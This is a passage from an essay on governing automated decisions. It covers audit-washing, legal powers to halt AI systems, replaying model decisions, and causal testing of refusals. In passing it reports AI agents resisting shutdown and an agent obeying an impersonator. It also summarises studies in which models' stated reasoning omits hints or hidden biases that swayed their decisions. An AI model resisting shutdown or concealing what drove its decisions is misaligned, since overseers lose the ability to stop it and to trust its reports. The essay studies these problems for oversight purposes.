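A weak audit may be worse than none. Goodman and Tréhu use "audit-washing" for cases where an inadequate audit gives false assurance and the company gets undeserved credit for being accountable. Gerchick and colleagues found likely examples in New York. One report colour-coded every result green, although the auditor had used only test data. Another auditor passed tools even where data on race or sex was missing for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which this auditor had failed anything.

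An honest audit can also have little effect. In 2018, under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups, Facebook commissioned a review of its civil rights record from Laura Murphy, a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union, and the lawyer Megan Cacace. Their 89-page final report, published in July 2020, was severe. They called the decision to leave up certain posts by President Trump one of several "significant setbacks for civil rights". Facebook promised to adopt more, but not all, of the proposals, and nobody could make it adopt them. Goodman and Tréhu conclude that the auditors were independent enough but had no agreed standard by which to pass or fail Facebook.

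They therefore want auditors to work to clear standards. New York's experience suggests that clear standards will not be enough. Under its law, auditors calculate the impact ratio by dividing a group's rate by the highest rate, so the ratio can never exceed 100%. Yet 54% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined contained a higher figure. Auditors had interpreted even this simple calculation in different ways, and nobody had corrected them. Brundage and colleagues propose a body that would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. It would be modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

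Another remedy is to change who pays the auditor. An auditor who depends on a company for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Wright and colleagues cite research on air pollution that found false data from both regulated firms and their outside auditors. Brundage and colleagues would not let the audited company pay at AAL-3 and above. At the levels they consider achievable now, they accept weaker safeguards, such as disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period before an auditor can take a job with the company. They call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors but have not settled on one.

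Gerchick and colleagues also want employers to file each audit with a public agency, which would post them all on one website and keep the old versions. Some employers in New York had replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address, so readers could no longer compare the two. A central register would prevent this, but an employer could still decide that the law doesn't cover its software and file nothing. Employers would also still have a reason not to order an audit, because they fear a low ratio will be used against them in court. Lawmakers could give employers that publish their audits some protection from lawsuits, but people whom the tool had treated unfairly might then lose their best evidence.

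Diakopoulos writes that an audit produces information but does not guarantee accountability, because others must understand the information and use it, for example to change a system or stop it. New York's department accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to review published audits more carefully. It did not agree to fully investigate the 17 possible violations that the Comptroller's staff had found.

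## The case for a power to halt

A faulty system can keep running after an audit finds the fault, as New York's law on hiring software allows. Investigations take even longer to change anything. If 1% of the lender's 100,000 decisions a year are wrong, it would make another 5,000 wrong decisions during a five-year inquiry. The Austrian credit case took more than five years. People who put halting first argue that somebody must be able to prevent those 5,000 errors, whatever the inquiry finds.

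Another argument for a power to halt is that stopping a system takes much less knowledge than explaining it. Suppose a manager at the lender sees the ratio of approval rates fall from 75% to 60%. She can send all new applications to loan officers that afternoon without knowing whether the cause is the points for residence, the new branch or a mistake in the data. She can do this even if the system kept no logs and no auditor has ever examined it.

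The same holds for a language model that nobody can interpret. As Perez explains, when an employee asks a model to send an email, the model only produces a request, and a separate program that holds the password to the email account sends the email. That program is ordinary software, so someone can stop it by revoking the password, closing the account or cutting the connection, whatever the model writes next. Some AI agents have resisted attempts to shut them down, so these controls must be out of the agent's reach.

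### What a halt requires

In *The Law of Stop* (revised October 2026), Perez objects to the term "kill switch" because a switch is only one of four things that a halt requires. Someone must be able to stop the system (technical affordances), someone must have the authority to stop it (interruption authority), there must be enough evidence to justify stopping it (epistemic triggers), and the knowledge of the people who have that evidence must count (epistemic standing).

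The technical questions include where a system can be stopped, how quickly, and what damage stopping it may do. The lender's formula runs in one place, so one command stops it. An AI agent has at least six places where somebody could intervene: the model, the connections to its tools, the server that runs its program, the servers that run the model, the processors underneath, and the power supply. Different firms usually control these places, and none allows a complete stop. If the provider stops the model, instructions already issued may still run. If the operator cuts off one tool, the program may try another. Cutting the power may corrupt the logs investigators need. In a report on managing the risks of agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude that no single actor can ensure that an agent is reliable and secure.

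Interruption authority determines who may stop what, under which conditions and over whose objections. Anyone may press the stop button on an escalator. In a Californian oil refinery, any employee may recommend a shutdown for safety reasons, but only the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one. Whoever gives the order also needs to be able to prove their identity. Perez cites a case in which a stranger changed his display name to that of an agent's owner. The agent then followed his instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrative rights.

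For an escalator, the epistemic trigger is an accident that anyone can see. A chemical plant has sensors that start a shutdown when a measurement crosses a fixed threshold. The lender could likewise decide in advance to suspend scoring if the approval ratio falls below 80%. Otherwise its managers may argue about whether 75% is bad enough while the system keeps refusing people.

Epistemic standing concerns whose knowledge can start or prevent a halt. On modern trains, a passenger who pulls the alarm between stations alerts the driver, who decides where to stop, so the passenger's knowledge counts for less than the driver's. At the lender, the people who know most about wrong refusals may be the applicants, and they have no way to start a halt. Perez also imagines an agent that lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child without an account, who can see the danger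 but has no way to stop the oven.

People may still fail to act when all four components are in place. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none pressed the marked stop button beside them. He died ten days later. Trained people also fail to act. Airline pilots are supposed to break off a landing if the approach is unstable, but research cited by Perez found that they do so only about 3% of the time.

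### What stopped harmful systems in practice

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms, to find out how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. The May 2026 version contained 1,480 incidents. He used 80 of them to develop his questions, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, answer them for the other 1,400. Each model read a summary and up to eight reports on every incident, without seeing the other's answers. Where they disagreed, he decided some cases himself and settled the rest by rules he had registered in advance. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

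Nothing stopped the system in 972 of these incidents, or about 80%. The other 241 break down as follows:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a company withdrawing its product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency or other executive body | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical cut-off built into the system | 32 |

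Institutions therefore accounted for 209 of the 241 stops. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016 after it began posting racist and antisemitic messages. California's motor-vehicle department suspended Pony.ai's driverless-testing permit in 2021, and a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro in 2022. The technical cut-off, which most people imagine when they hear "kill switch", was the rarest of the five.

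Perez set out to count only interruptions of harm in progress, so the 80% can include systems that were withdrawn afterwards. In 2016, for example, a security robot in a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child, causing a scrape and minor bruising, and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but the incident counts as "no stop" because the collision was already over.

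He did not apply this rule evenly. He counted Uber's suspension of its tests after the Tempe crash as a stop, along with the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX airliner after two fatal crashes, although in both cases the deaths had already happened. The risk of further crashes does not justify the difference, because the mall's robots might also have hit another child. The database is also biased. It is probably missing successful halts, because there is often nothing to report when someone stops a system before it does any harm.

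The two models also assessed whether anyone could have stopped the system in the 972 incidents where nobody did. They found that a stop was possible in principle in all of them. In 340, a stop was available but went unused, as at Davis station. In the other 632, something needed to stop the system was missing.

In 506 of the 632, the technical means existed, but no law or institution gave anyone the authority or the duty to use them. Perez gives the example of COMPAS, the reoffending program that ProPublica audited. Defendants challenged it in court, but no institution was responsible for reviewing or suspending it. In the remaining 126, the technology did not yet exist. In 2016, for instance, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white trailer that its cameras did not distinguish from the bright sky, and the driver died. No existing system could have stopped the car in time.

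The balance changes as systems become more autonomous:

| Kind of system | Legal element missing | Technical element missing | Legal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not agentic | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Assists a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agentic | 5 | 30 | 14% |
| All | 506 | 126 | 80% |

The law is usually missing for a system like the lender's, while the technology is usually missing for agents (30 of 35 cases). But Perez counts self-driving cars and robots as agentic, and they make up 23 of those 30. Only six are the kind of software agent that reads files and sends emails, which is too few to support a general claim about such agents.

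Agentic systems were also the most likely to be stopped at all, in 32% of incidents, compared with 18% for non-agentic systems. He reports this result with caution, because the models' assessments of how autonomous a system was often differed.

### How far to trust the coding

The two models agreed on whether AI was central to the harm in 91% of incidents, on what stopped the system in 80%, and on whether anyone could have stopped it in 60%. Some of this agreement is luck, particularly when most answers are the same. A measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

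κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

where p is the observed share of agreement and c is the share that chance alone would produce. On what stopped the system, p is 0.80 and κ is 0.46, which implies that c is about 0.63. Two coders who guessed, but answered "no stop" as often as the models did, would therefore have agreed 63% of the time. On whether a stop was possible, κ is only 0.32. There is no agreement figure for the split between legal and technical causes, because Perez recorded it only after settling the disagreements.

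Both models can also make the same mistake. He rechecked 24 incidents on which they had agreed, mostly harder cases, and changed his coding of five. He found the same pattern in the 677 incidents that both models had coded identically without any rule or correction, of which 83% had no stop.

The finding that the missing element is usually authority depends heavily on one coding convention. When people spread AI-generated content such as deepfakes through online platforms, the coding rules classify the missing element as legal, because victims have no right to removal that works across borders. One could equally call it technical, because no platform can reliably screen such content before it appears. Perez tested the convention on the 78 cases where a rule based on it had settled a disagreement between the models. If all 78 were counted as technical, the legal share would fall from 80% to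 68%.

That test is too lenient, because the models had already applied the convention while coding. In 249 of the 506 legal cases, both models cited the convention in their reasons. Excluding those 249 cases lowers the legal share to 257 of 383, or 67%, and counting them all as technical lowers it to 257 of 632, or 41%. A reader who thinks the main obstacle to stopping deepfakes is technical could draw the opposite conclusion from the same data.

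### What the law requires

Perez then examined forty instruments for governing AI, including laws, international agreements, technical standards and companies' own safety frameworks. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop something: the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, and five laws from Korea, China and Vietnam. Most of the seven apply to a service or a particular use, not to the running system. California's law, for example, requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of finding that the customer has altered the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated, but the system keeps running for everyone else. The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind provide for delaying or withholding a model, but not for halting one already in use.

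The survey understates how much law applies because it leaves out laws on activities that now use AI, such as vehicle codes and employment law. Under such laws, a motor-vehicle agency suspended Pony.ai's permit and an aviation regulator grounded the 737 MAX. A banking regulator may similarly be able to restrict a lender under rules that don't mention AI.

The AI Act has the most developed set of stopping provisions of any instrument in the survey outside Asia. Its powers are divided among several actors:

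| Provision | Who acts | What they can or must do |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14(4)(e) | The person whom the deployer assigns to oversee a high-risk system | Interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar control, which the provider must build in and which must bring the system to a halt in a safe state |
| Article 26(5) | The deployer | Suspend its own use if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, and inform the provider or distributor and the authority |
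| Article 79 | The national market surveillance authority | Require the operator to correct, withdraw or recall a system, normally within 15 working days at most, and restrict or withdraw it itself if the operator does not |
| Article 93(1)(c) | The European Commission | Require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it |

A provider that ignores the Commission faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 93 is the only binding provision in the survey that applies to a general-purpose model rather than to a system built on it.

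Suppose the lender buys a scoring model that twenty other banks also use, and that the high-risk duties, due to start for credit scoring in December 2027, already apply. A loan officer the lender has assigned to oversee the model can press the stop control. If the lender has reason to think the model presents a risk, it must suspend its own use and tell the supplier and the authority. The other twenty banks can keep using the model until the supplier withdraws it, the authority acts, or each bank reaches the same conclusion.

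No public authority may use the stop control in Article 14 of the Act. An authority can order a recall, which the Act defines broadly enough to include disabling a system that customers already have, but the authority has to act through the company. The Act also requires the parties to notify one another, but it does not require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped running.

Another weakness of the lender's duty to suspend is that the lender itself judges whether there is a risk. It relies on the supplier's instructions to do so, and Perez notes that deployers usually cannot inspect the model. A firm that earns money from fast approvals also has a reason to find no risk. The overseer may not do much better. The legal scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms and concluded that people cannot perform the checks these policies expect. Overseers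 tend to defer to a machine even when it is wrong, and their attention drifts when they rarely have to intervene.

A refused applicant cannot halt the system that refused her. She can complain to the market surveillance authority, which only has to take her complaint into account. Perez thinks it right that she can contest her own refusal but not stop the whole system, because she wants the decision changed and one wrong decision does not prove that the others are wrong. But the Act sets no number of complaints about the same fault, such as 500, at which the authority must decide whether to stop the system.

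The US Congress has not given any authority a specific power to halt a running AI system. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the House in July 2026, would require large developers to be able to stop their models and cut off users, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so after certain incidents.

### Decisions already made

The power to halt automated decisions does not include the power to reopen past ones. If the lender halts its scoring on Monday, the applicant it refused on Friday still has no loan, and somebody has to reopen her case. The Australian government had already stopped raising welfare debts by the automated method known as robodebt when a court set aside one woman's debt in November 2019. The halt prevented new debts of that kind, but she still needed a court order to remove hers.

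How hard it is to reopen decisions depends on the fault and the records kept. Suppose the lender raised its cut-off from 600 to 620 by mistake. If it kept the scores, it can list everyone who scored between 600 and 619 since the change and offer them all a loan. If it kept only the word "refused", it has to ask every refused applicant for their details again. If the fault is instead that some applicants' records include other customers' missed payments, the lender has to check each missed payment against its source.

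Most rights to have a decision reconsidered depend on the affected person asking. The GDPR gives people this right for some decisions that a machine makes alone. From January 2027, Colorado will let people ask for human review after an adverse automated decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". Neither right helps someone who doesn't know that a faulty system refused her, and someone refused years ago may have had no reason to look into it. A regulator that orders a halt could also order the operator to find and contact everyone affected. Perez found no instrument that fully sets out what must happen after a halt, including what the operator must preserve and when it may restart the system.

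An agent's actions can be harder to reverse than a refusal. By the time someone halts the agent, it may have sent messages, placed orders, made payments and changed database records. Perez therefore wants the law to delay the final effect of certain actions so that someone can intervene before the damage becomes permanent, for example by holding a transfer before it settles or keeping deleted files recoverable for a time. He would limit such delays to actions that could do enough harm to justify the wait, and make exceptions where waiting would be dangerous.

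### Copies that survive

A company that stops using a model still has it. Everalbum, whose photo app Ever collected users' pictures, used some of them to train facial recognition without proper consent. If the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had only made Everalbum stop collecting pictures, or even destroy them, it would have kept the models it had trained on them. In 2021 the FTC therefore ordered it to delete, within ninety days, any models or algorithms developed even partly from users' biometric information.

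An order in February 2024 required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete, within 45 days, the photographs and videos it had collected for facial recognition, along with any data, models or algorithms it had derived from them. The order also banned the company from using facial recognition in its shops or on its retail websites for five years. The ban is important because a company that has deleted one model can buy another.

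Both orders require the company to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. A false statement would be perjury, which gives managers a strong reason to tell the truth, but outsiders still have to rely on the company's word. Someone can copy a model's parameters in minutes, and further training can change a copy beyond recognition. The cryptographic methods that prove which model produced a decision do not solve this problem, because proof that one copy is gone does not rule out others. Perez points out that the value of a deletion order depends on whether somebody can check compliance independently. An agency that supervises a company for years has a better chance of doing so than a court that issues one order.

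### When stopping does harm

The main objection to a strong power to halt is that people depend on the systems it would stop. If a benefits office suspends the software that calculates payments, it prevents wrong refusals but may also delay money that people need for rent that week. The more essential the service, the more harm a mistaken halt does, and the people harmed may have had nothing to do with the fault. When a US government directive led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide in June 2026, users the directive did not concern also lost access. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) treats shutdown as one way to enforce limits on agents, but warns that it may be "costly or impractical" where the stakes are high.

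The US drilling ban of 2010 shows how long such costs can last. After the Deepwater Horizon oil-rig disaster, the Department of the Interior banned deepwater drilling for six months. A court suspended the ban, criticising the department for assuming that every rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed. The department then issued a second ban with the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. Perez cites an estimate that the Gulf Coast lost about 60,000 jobs.

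A halt can also be dangerous. In July 2013 a train carrying crude oil stood overnight on a slope above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic. A fire broke out in the locomotive, and the firefighters shut down the engine, as the railway's instructions required. This left no engine running to supply the air brakes, and the driver had set too few hand brakes to hold the train without them. The air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and 47 people died. Similarly, stopping an agent halfway through a transfer between a customer's accounts could leave the money in neither account. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to halt in a "safe state", but it doesn't define the term.

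Perez accepts that a law on halting AI systems must consider the danger of stopping too much as well as too little. He proposes that emergency orders name the specific activity to be stopped, give reasons, and expire after a short time unless the authority shows again that they are necessary. Affected parties could ask for a prompt review. He would also require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain minimum services, such as sorting patients by urgency or authorising payments, without the AI system.

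His last proposal probably matters most, because a halt does much less harm when there is a fallback. The lender makes about 400 decisions per working day. If a loan officer can handle 20 a day, it needs 20 officers to replace the scoring, or fewer if applicants can wait. A lender that still employs them can suspend its scoring on fairly weak evidence and lose little if the suspicion is wrong. If it dismissed them when it bought the software, every halt will stop its lending, and its managers will be much slower to order one.

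## Can the basis of a decision be recovered afterwards?

Anyone who reopens past refusals after a halt has to find out what each one was based on. This takes a minute with the lender's formula, because the inputs, weights and cut-off are enough to redo the calculation. If the lender instead has a language model read each applicant's documents and answer "approve" or "refuse", a good log contains all the model's inputs and outputs but may not show why it gave that answer. The Tempe log had the same gap, since it recorded that the system classified the woman as "other" but not why. Nian and colleagues describe this gap in the records of AI agents, which list what each step did but not what it relied on, so an investigator has to infer the connection.

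Some people trust an investigator to work out the basis of a decision from a complete record. Others would rather have the model write down its reasons when it decides. Experiments now provide evidence on both approaches.

### Running the model again

The obvious first step is to run the model on the same file and see whether it refuses again. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, write a language model's output as

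y = F(x, s; M, D, T; B)

where x is the prompt and s the seed for the random choices. M is the model's code and parameters, D the software and chips that run it, and T a set of values that control how the chips do their sums. B is the batch, meaning the other requests that the server handles at the same moment. For the lender, that comes to the following list:

| What to keep | In the lender's case | What goes wrong without it |
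|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact parameters in use that day | A later version may decide differently |
| Full prompt | The lender's standing instructions as well as the applicant's documents | The investigator tests a question that nobody asked |
| Retrieved documents | The page of lending policy that the software looked up | The page may have changed since |
| Tool results | The credit agency's reply | A new query returns today's data |
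| Sampling settings | The seed, and the temperature, which sets how much chance enters the choice of words | The model draws different words |
| State of the computing system | Software version, type and number of chips, size of the batch | The sums round differently |

A lender that rents its model over the internet has the prompt and the answer, but depends on the provider for much of the rest of the record. If the provider has retired and deleted the model, nobody can run the decision again.

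An investigator also needs evidence that the system she is running is the one that made the decision. AlixPartners, a consultancy that investigates faulty algorithms, feeds historical inputs into a rebuilt copy and compares the results with the historical outputs. In one regulatory case it spent "a significant period" adjusting the copy until it could show the regulator that the copy behaved like the original. Once investigators have corrected the fault in the copy, they can also run all the old inputs through it and count how many decisions change.

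### Why the same file can get a different answer

A conventional program rerun on the same input should reproduce its old output exactly, but a language model often doesn't, even at a temperature of 0, where it always picks the most probable next word and chance should play no part.

The cause is rounding. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,230, it gets 1,234 and rounds to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,238 and rounds to 1,240. Real chips keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects the last of them. If two words are almost equally probable, this small difference can decide which one the model picks.

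Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) attributes differences in a language model's answers to the same request to changes in server load. Servers process many customers' requests together, and the software adds numbers in a different order for a large batch than for a small one. An applicant's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server was, although no other customer's data enters her calculation. A server that receives exactly the same set of requests twice will give the same answers twice. Many engineers had blamed the chip's parallel cores, which finish their work in an unpredictable order, but running a language model normally involves no step where that order matters.

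The company tested this in September 2025 with Qwen3-235B, an openly published model. It gave the model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 texts had the same first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The company then replaced the arithmetic routines with ones that add in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. In a separate test on a smaller model, the best version of the new routines took 42 seconds to produce 1,000 short replies, compared with 26 seconds for the ordinary software.

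According to *Vosti* (2026), vLLM and SGLang, which many companies use to run language models, now offer related modes, as does the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In early versions, one request for a repeatable answer slowed every request processed with it. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran eleven requests together at 931 tokens a second, but the speed fell to 415 for all of them when one required a repeatable answer. Their method generates text at full speed and then, only for the requests that need it, recomputes the text in stretches of fixed size and discards whatever doesn't match. Xin and colleagues fix only the few values through which the batch affects the order of addition. By their measurements, this adds 4% to 17% to the time per token, whereas the built-in modes multiply it by between 1.7 and 10.

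Cost is therefore no longer a good excuse for a lender that runs its own model not to make its decisions repeatable. Repeating a decision exactly still requires the same model, software and settings on the same type and number of chips, so the lender has to choose a repeatable mode before it makes the decision.

Without such a mode, a second run can occasionally change the decision itself. Xin and colleagues gave two models 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load. With ordinary software, the wording changed on 790 problems for one model and 484 for the other, but the final answer changed on only 33 (2.5%) and 16 (1.2%). Loan applications may behave differently, but at those rates between 1,200 and 2,500 of the lender's 100,000 decisions a year would vary with the load. Most of those would presumably be close calls. So if the record of a close call shows a refusal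 and a replay produces an approval, the mismatch does not prove that somebody falsified the record.

An investigator who cannot replay a decision exactly can still run a statistical check, comparing each token of the recorded text with the one her own copy of the model picks using the same seed. Her copy picks each token based on the recorded text before it, so one mismatch does not affect later comparisons. In tests of this method, *DiFR* found that more than 98% of tokens matched in honest runs. Within 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly detect a provider that had compressed its model's parameters to four bits each. But an output of just "refuse" is about one token long, which is seldom enough for a reliable verdict. An investigator has much more to check if the lender has the model write a page of reasoning.

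### Changing one factor

A perfect replay shows that the model produced the refusal from that file. To learn which part of the file mattered, the investigator has to change part of it and run the model again.

Suppose a refused applicant suspects that the spelling mistakes in her letter counted against her. An investigator runs her file 100 times unchanged, and the model refuses 70 times. The investigator then corrects only the spelling and gets 30 refusals in another 100 runs. The mistakes clearly influence the model. But it still refuses 30 times in 100 without them, so it might have refused this applicant anyway.

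Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give a way to calculate how likely that is. They define the *probability of necessity* (PN) as the probability that an outcome would not have happened without a factor, given that both in fact occurred. Imagine that each of the 100 runs has its own luck, and that the investigator could use the same luck twice, once with each letter. Every run would then belong to one of four groups. She doesn't know how large the groups are, but the first two must add up to 70, and the first and third to 30. Two extreme cases fit her results:

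| With the same luck, the model would | Mistakes matter least | Mistakes matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse with either letter | 30 | 0 |
| Refuse only with the mistakes | 40 | 70 |
| Refuse only without the mistakes | 0 | 30 |
| Approve with either letter | 30 | 0 |

The applicant's refusal is one of the 70 in the first two rows. The first row can't exceed 30, because only 30 runs ended in refusal with the corrected letter. At least 40 of the 70 therefore depended on the mistakes, which is 57%. The first row may also be empty, in which case all 70 did. In general, if p₁ is the rate of refusal with the factor and p₀ the rate without it,

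max(0, p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁

With 0.70 and 0.30 the limits are 0.40/0.70, or 57%, and 0.70/0.70, or 100%.

Both limits hold only if nothing else that affects the decision differs between the two sets of runs. The investigator can largely guarantee this because she chooses the letter herself, though a careless correction might also change the letter's tone. The system must also be the one that refused the applicant, and the original run must have been subject to the same kind of randomness as the reruns. If she can also assume that spelling mistakes never help anyone, the third row is empty and the probability is exactly 57%.

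The reruns must also use the applicant's own file, because an average over other people can be very misleading. Tian and Pearl show this with an invented lawsuit over a drug. In a trial, 16 of 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 of 1,000 die without it, which suggests that the drug caused about one in eight of the deaths among those who took it. Outside the trial, half of all patients choose the drug, and 2 of every 1,000 who take it die, compared with 28 of every 1,000 who avoid it. Those 28 deaths are 1.4% of the 2,000 patients in both groups combined, which equals the trial's death rate without the drug. This means that if nobody had taken the drug, only those 28 patients would have died, so the drug caused both deaths among the people who chose it.

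### More probable than not

Civil courts commonly decide on the balance of probabilities, so a claim succeeds if it is more likely true than false. A lower limit of 57% passes that test. Courts in drug and chemical cases have often asked whether the exposure more than doubled the risk. Tian and Pearl show that this rule is cautious, since a doubled risk already puts the lower limit at 50%. In the applicant's case, the mistakes multiply the risk of refusal by 2.3.

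The 57% lower limit is an estimate, and *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) warns that such limits carry their own statistical uncertainty. With 100 runs of each kind, the uncertainty is large, with a 95% range of about 41% to 69%. An operator's lawyer would point to the 41%. If the investigator did 1,000 runs of each kind and got the same percentages, the range would shrink to between 52% and 61%.

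More runs will never close the gap between 57% and 100%, because both columns of the table predict the same 70 and 30 refusals. So the method can support a finding that the spelling probably caused the refusal, but not that it certainly did.

Some lawyers distrust any verdict that comes from percentages alone. *Causality and Association* (2007) discusses a standard example, in which a taxi has injured someone and three quarters of the taxis in town are blue. On these numbers, the company that runs the blue taxis is probably responsible, but many people would hesitate to hold it liable for a single accident just because it owns more cars. The applicant's evidence is better because it comes from experiments on her own file and the system that refused her, whereas the taxi figures contain nothing about how the accident happened.

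An investigator can sometimes go further with language models. Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017), in *The Probability of Causation*, explain that information about the inner workings of a process can narrow the limits, and here the process is a computer program. Many such programs choose a word by adding a random amount, fixed by the seed, to each candidate's score and taking the highest total. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the model scores "refuse" 0.85 above "approve" when the letter has mistakes and 0.85 below it when the letter has none, which gives refusal rates of 70% and 30%. If the seed in the applicant's run favoured "refuse" by 0.3, then "refuse" wins by 1.15 with the mistakes and loses by 0.55 without them, so the mistakes were decisive. If the seed favoured "refuse" by 1.2, the model would have refused her either way.

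A lender that kept the seed and can replay the run exactly could thus replace "at least 57%" with a yes or no. This works so cleanly only if the model answers immediately. If it first writes a page of reasoning, the corrected letter changes some early word, the rest of the text diverges, and the same random amounts are applied to different words.

An investigator who reruns an agent's decision must feed the agent its recorded tool results, since calling the tools again could, for example, send an email a second time. But if she changes a factor to see whether it affected the decision, the agent may make a database query that it did not make the first time, and there will be no recorded result. She then has to invent one or rebuild the database as it was that day.

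### Reasons in the model's own words

Causal testing requires the investigator to already suspect the spelling. Her work would be much easier if she could read the reasons the model wrote as it decided. Many models now write a long "thinking" text before their answer, and researchers have tested whether these texts mention what influenced the result. They ask a question, ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, and select the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. The hint evidently made the difference in these cases, so a faithful account should mention it.

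Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a well-known study of this kind in 2025. As *Lie to Me* (2026) summarises it, they found reasoning models that did not acknowledge the hints even in their thinking texts. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) later separated the thinking from the answer in 10,506 cases where a hint had swayed an openly published model:

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
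|---|---|
| In both the thinking and the answer | 32.4% |
| Only in the thinking | 55.4% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

The thinking text mentioned the hint in about 88% of cases, and the answer mentioned it in about 33%. A lender that stores only the answers would lose the mention in most cases. The 88% figure probably overstates honesty, because the researchers looked for keywords, and a model can repeat a hint without admitting that it relied on it.

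The measured share of faithful reasoning depends heavily on how it is judged. *Lie to Me* judged the same material in two ways. A language model classed 69.7% of the reasoning as faithful, while a procedure that began with a keyword search classed 82.6% that way. Most of the gap came from hints about what the user believed and hints that appealed to consistency. Either figure alone would give a court a misleading impression of precision.

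Hints are artificial, but models can also leave influences out of their stated reasons in more realistic tasks, such as deciding loan applications. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for factors that change a model's decisions without appearing among those reasons. One language model reads a few applications and guesses which factors might affect the decision. Software then produces two versions of each application, with and without a given factor, and the model under test decides both. If significantly more decisions flip in one direction than in the other, and the model cites the factor in no more than 30% of the flipped cases, the researchers count the factor as a hidden influence. They tested seven models on loans, hiring and university admissions.

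On 2,500 invented loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher when applicants mentioned a minority religion than when the same applicants did not. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision differed between the two versions. In one pair with identical finances, the model wrote in the rejection that the applicant's debts were too high for her income, and in the approval that her creditworthiness outweighed them. Both explanations refer to real figures in the file, so nobody who read only the rejection would have found anything wrong with it.

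The effects were mostly small. In the hiring test they were 3 to 5 points, generally in favour of women and of names that Americans associate with Black people. About a third of all the reported effects have 95% ranges that include zero. The models often did cite a factor that had affected their decisions. All seven models date from 2025, so current ones may do better or worse.

A small average effect also reveals very little about why one person was refused. Suppose the model refuses 40% of applicants who mention no religion and 36.3% of the same applicants when they mention a minority one. By Tian and Pearl's formula, the probability that not mentioning a minority religion decided a given refusal is at least 3.7/40, or about 9%. Arcuschin and colleagues can show a regulator that the model has a hidden preference, but an applicant who wants to know whether it caused her refusal needs reruns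 of her own file.

Stated reasons are still a good source of possible causes to test. If the thinking text mentions the spelling, the investigator knows to correct it and test again. She learns little about whether the spelling affected the decision if the text doesn't mention it.

### Explanation methods that disagree

Operators can also use software that works out from the outside how much each input contributed to a decision, but different programs give different answers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports an earlier comparison of six methods on four benchmarks, in which methods treated as interchangeable had median rank correlations below 0.5. (A value of 1 means that two methods rank the factors in the same order, and 0 means that their orders are unrelated.) With five factors, for example, the correlation is exactly 0.5 if the second ranking swaps first place with third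 and fourth with fifth. An applicant whose letter named only the top factor would then get a different reason from each method.

Explanation methods sometimes disagree even on whether a factor counted for or against the applicant. *XALIGN* (2026), which includes German credit data among its examples, found such disagreements among three common methods, TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME.

Much of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. *GRANITE* (2026) traces it to two choices: what a method puts in place of a factor when it "removes" it, and how it divides the credit when factors work together. The first choice determines whom the applicant is compared with, and changing that comparison reordered the reasons for her 612. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* concludes that disagreement reveals a fault only when both methods use the same settings and the same comparison.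 A regulator could remove much of the confusion, and stop lenders from choosing whichever comparison suits them, by prescribing one in advance.

Prescribing an explanation method would not help a lender that has lost the model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) used one method to explain pairs of different models that made the same prediction about the same case. In 76.8% of the pairs, the two explanations differed on at least one of the three most important factors, and in 8% they shared none. Repeated runs on a single model gave identical explanations, so the differences came from the models. If a lender replaces its model and an applicant then asks about an earlier refusal, the new model may refuse her too, but an explanation of its refusal is weak evidence of what the old model relied on.

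### Human reasons and readable models

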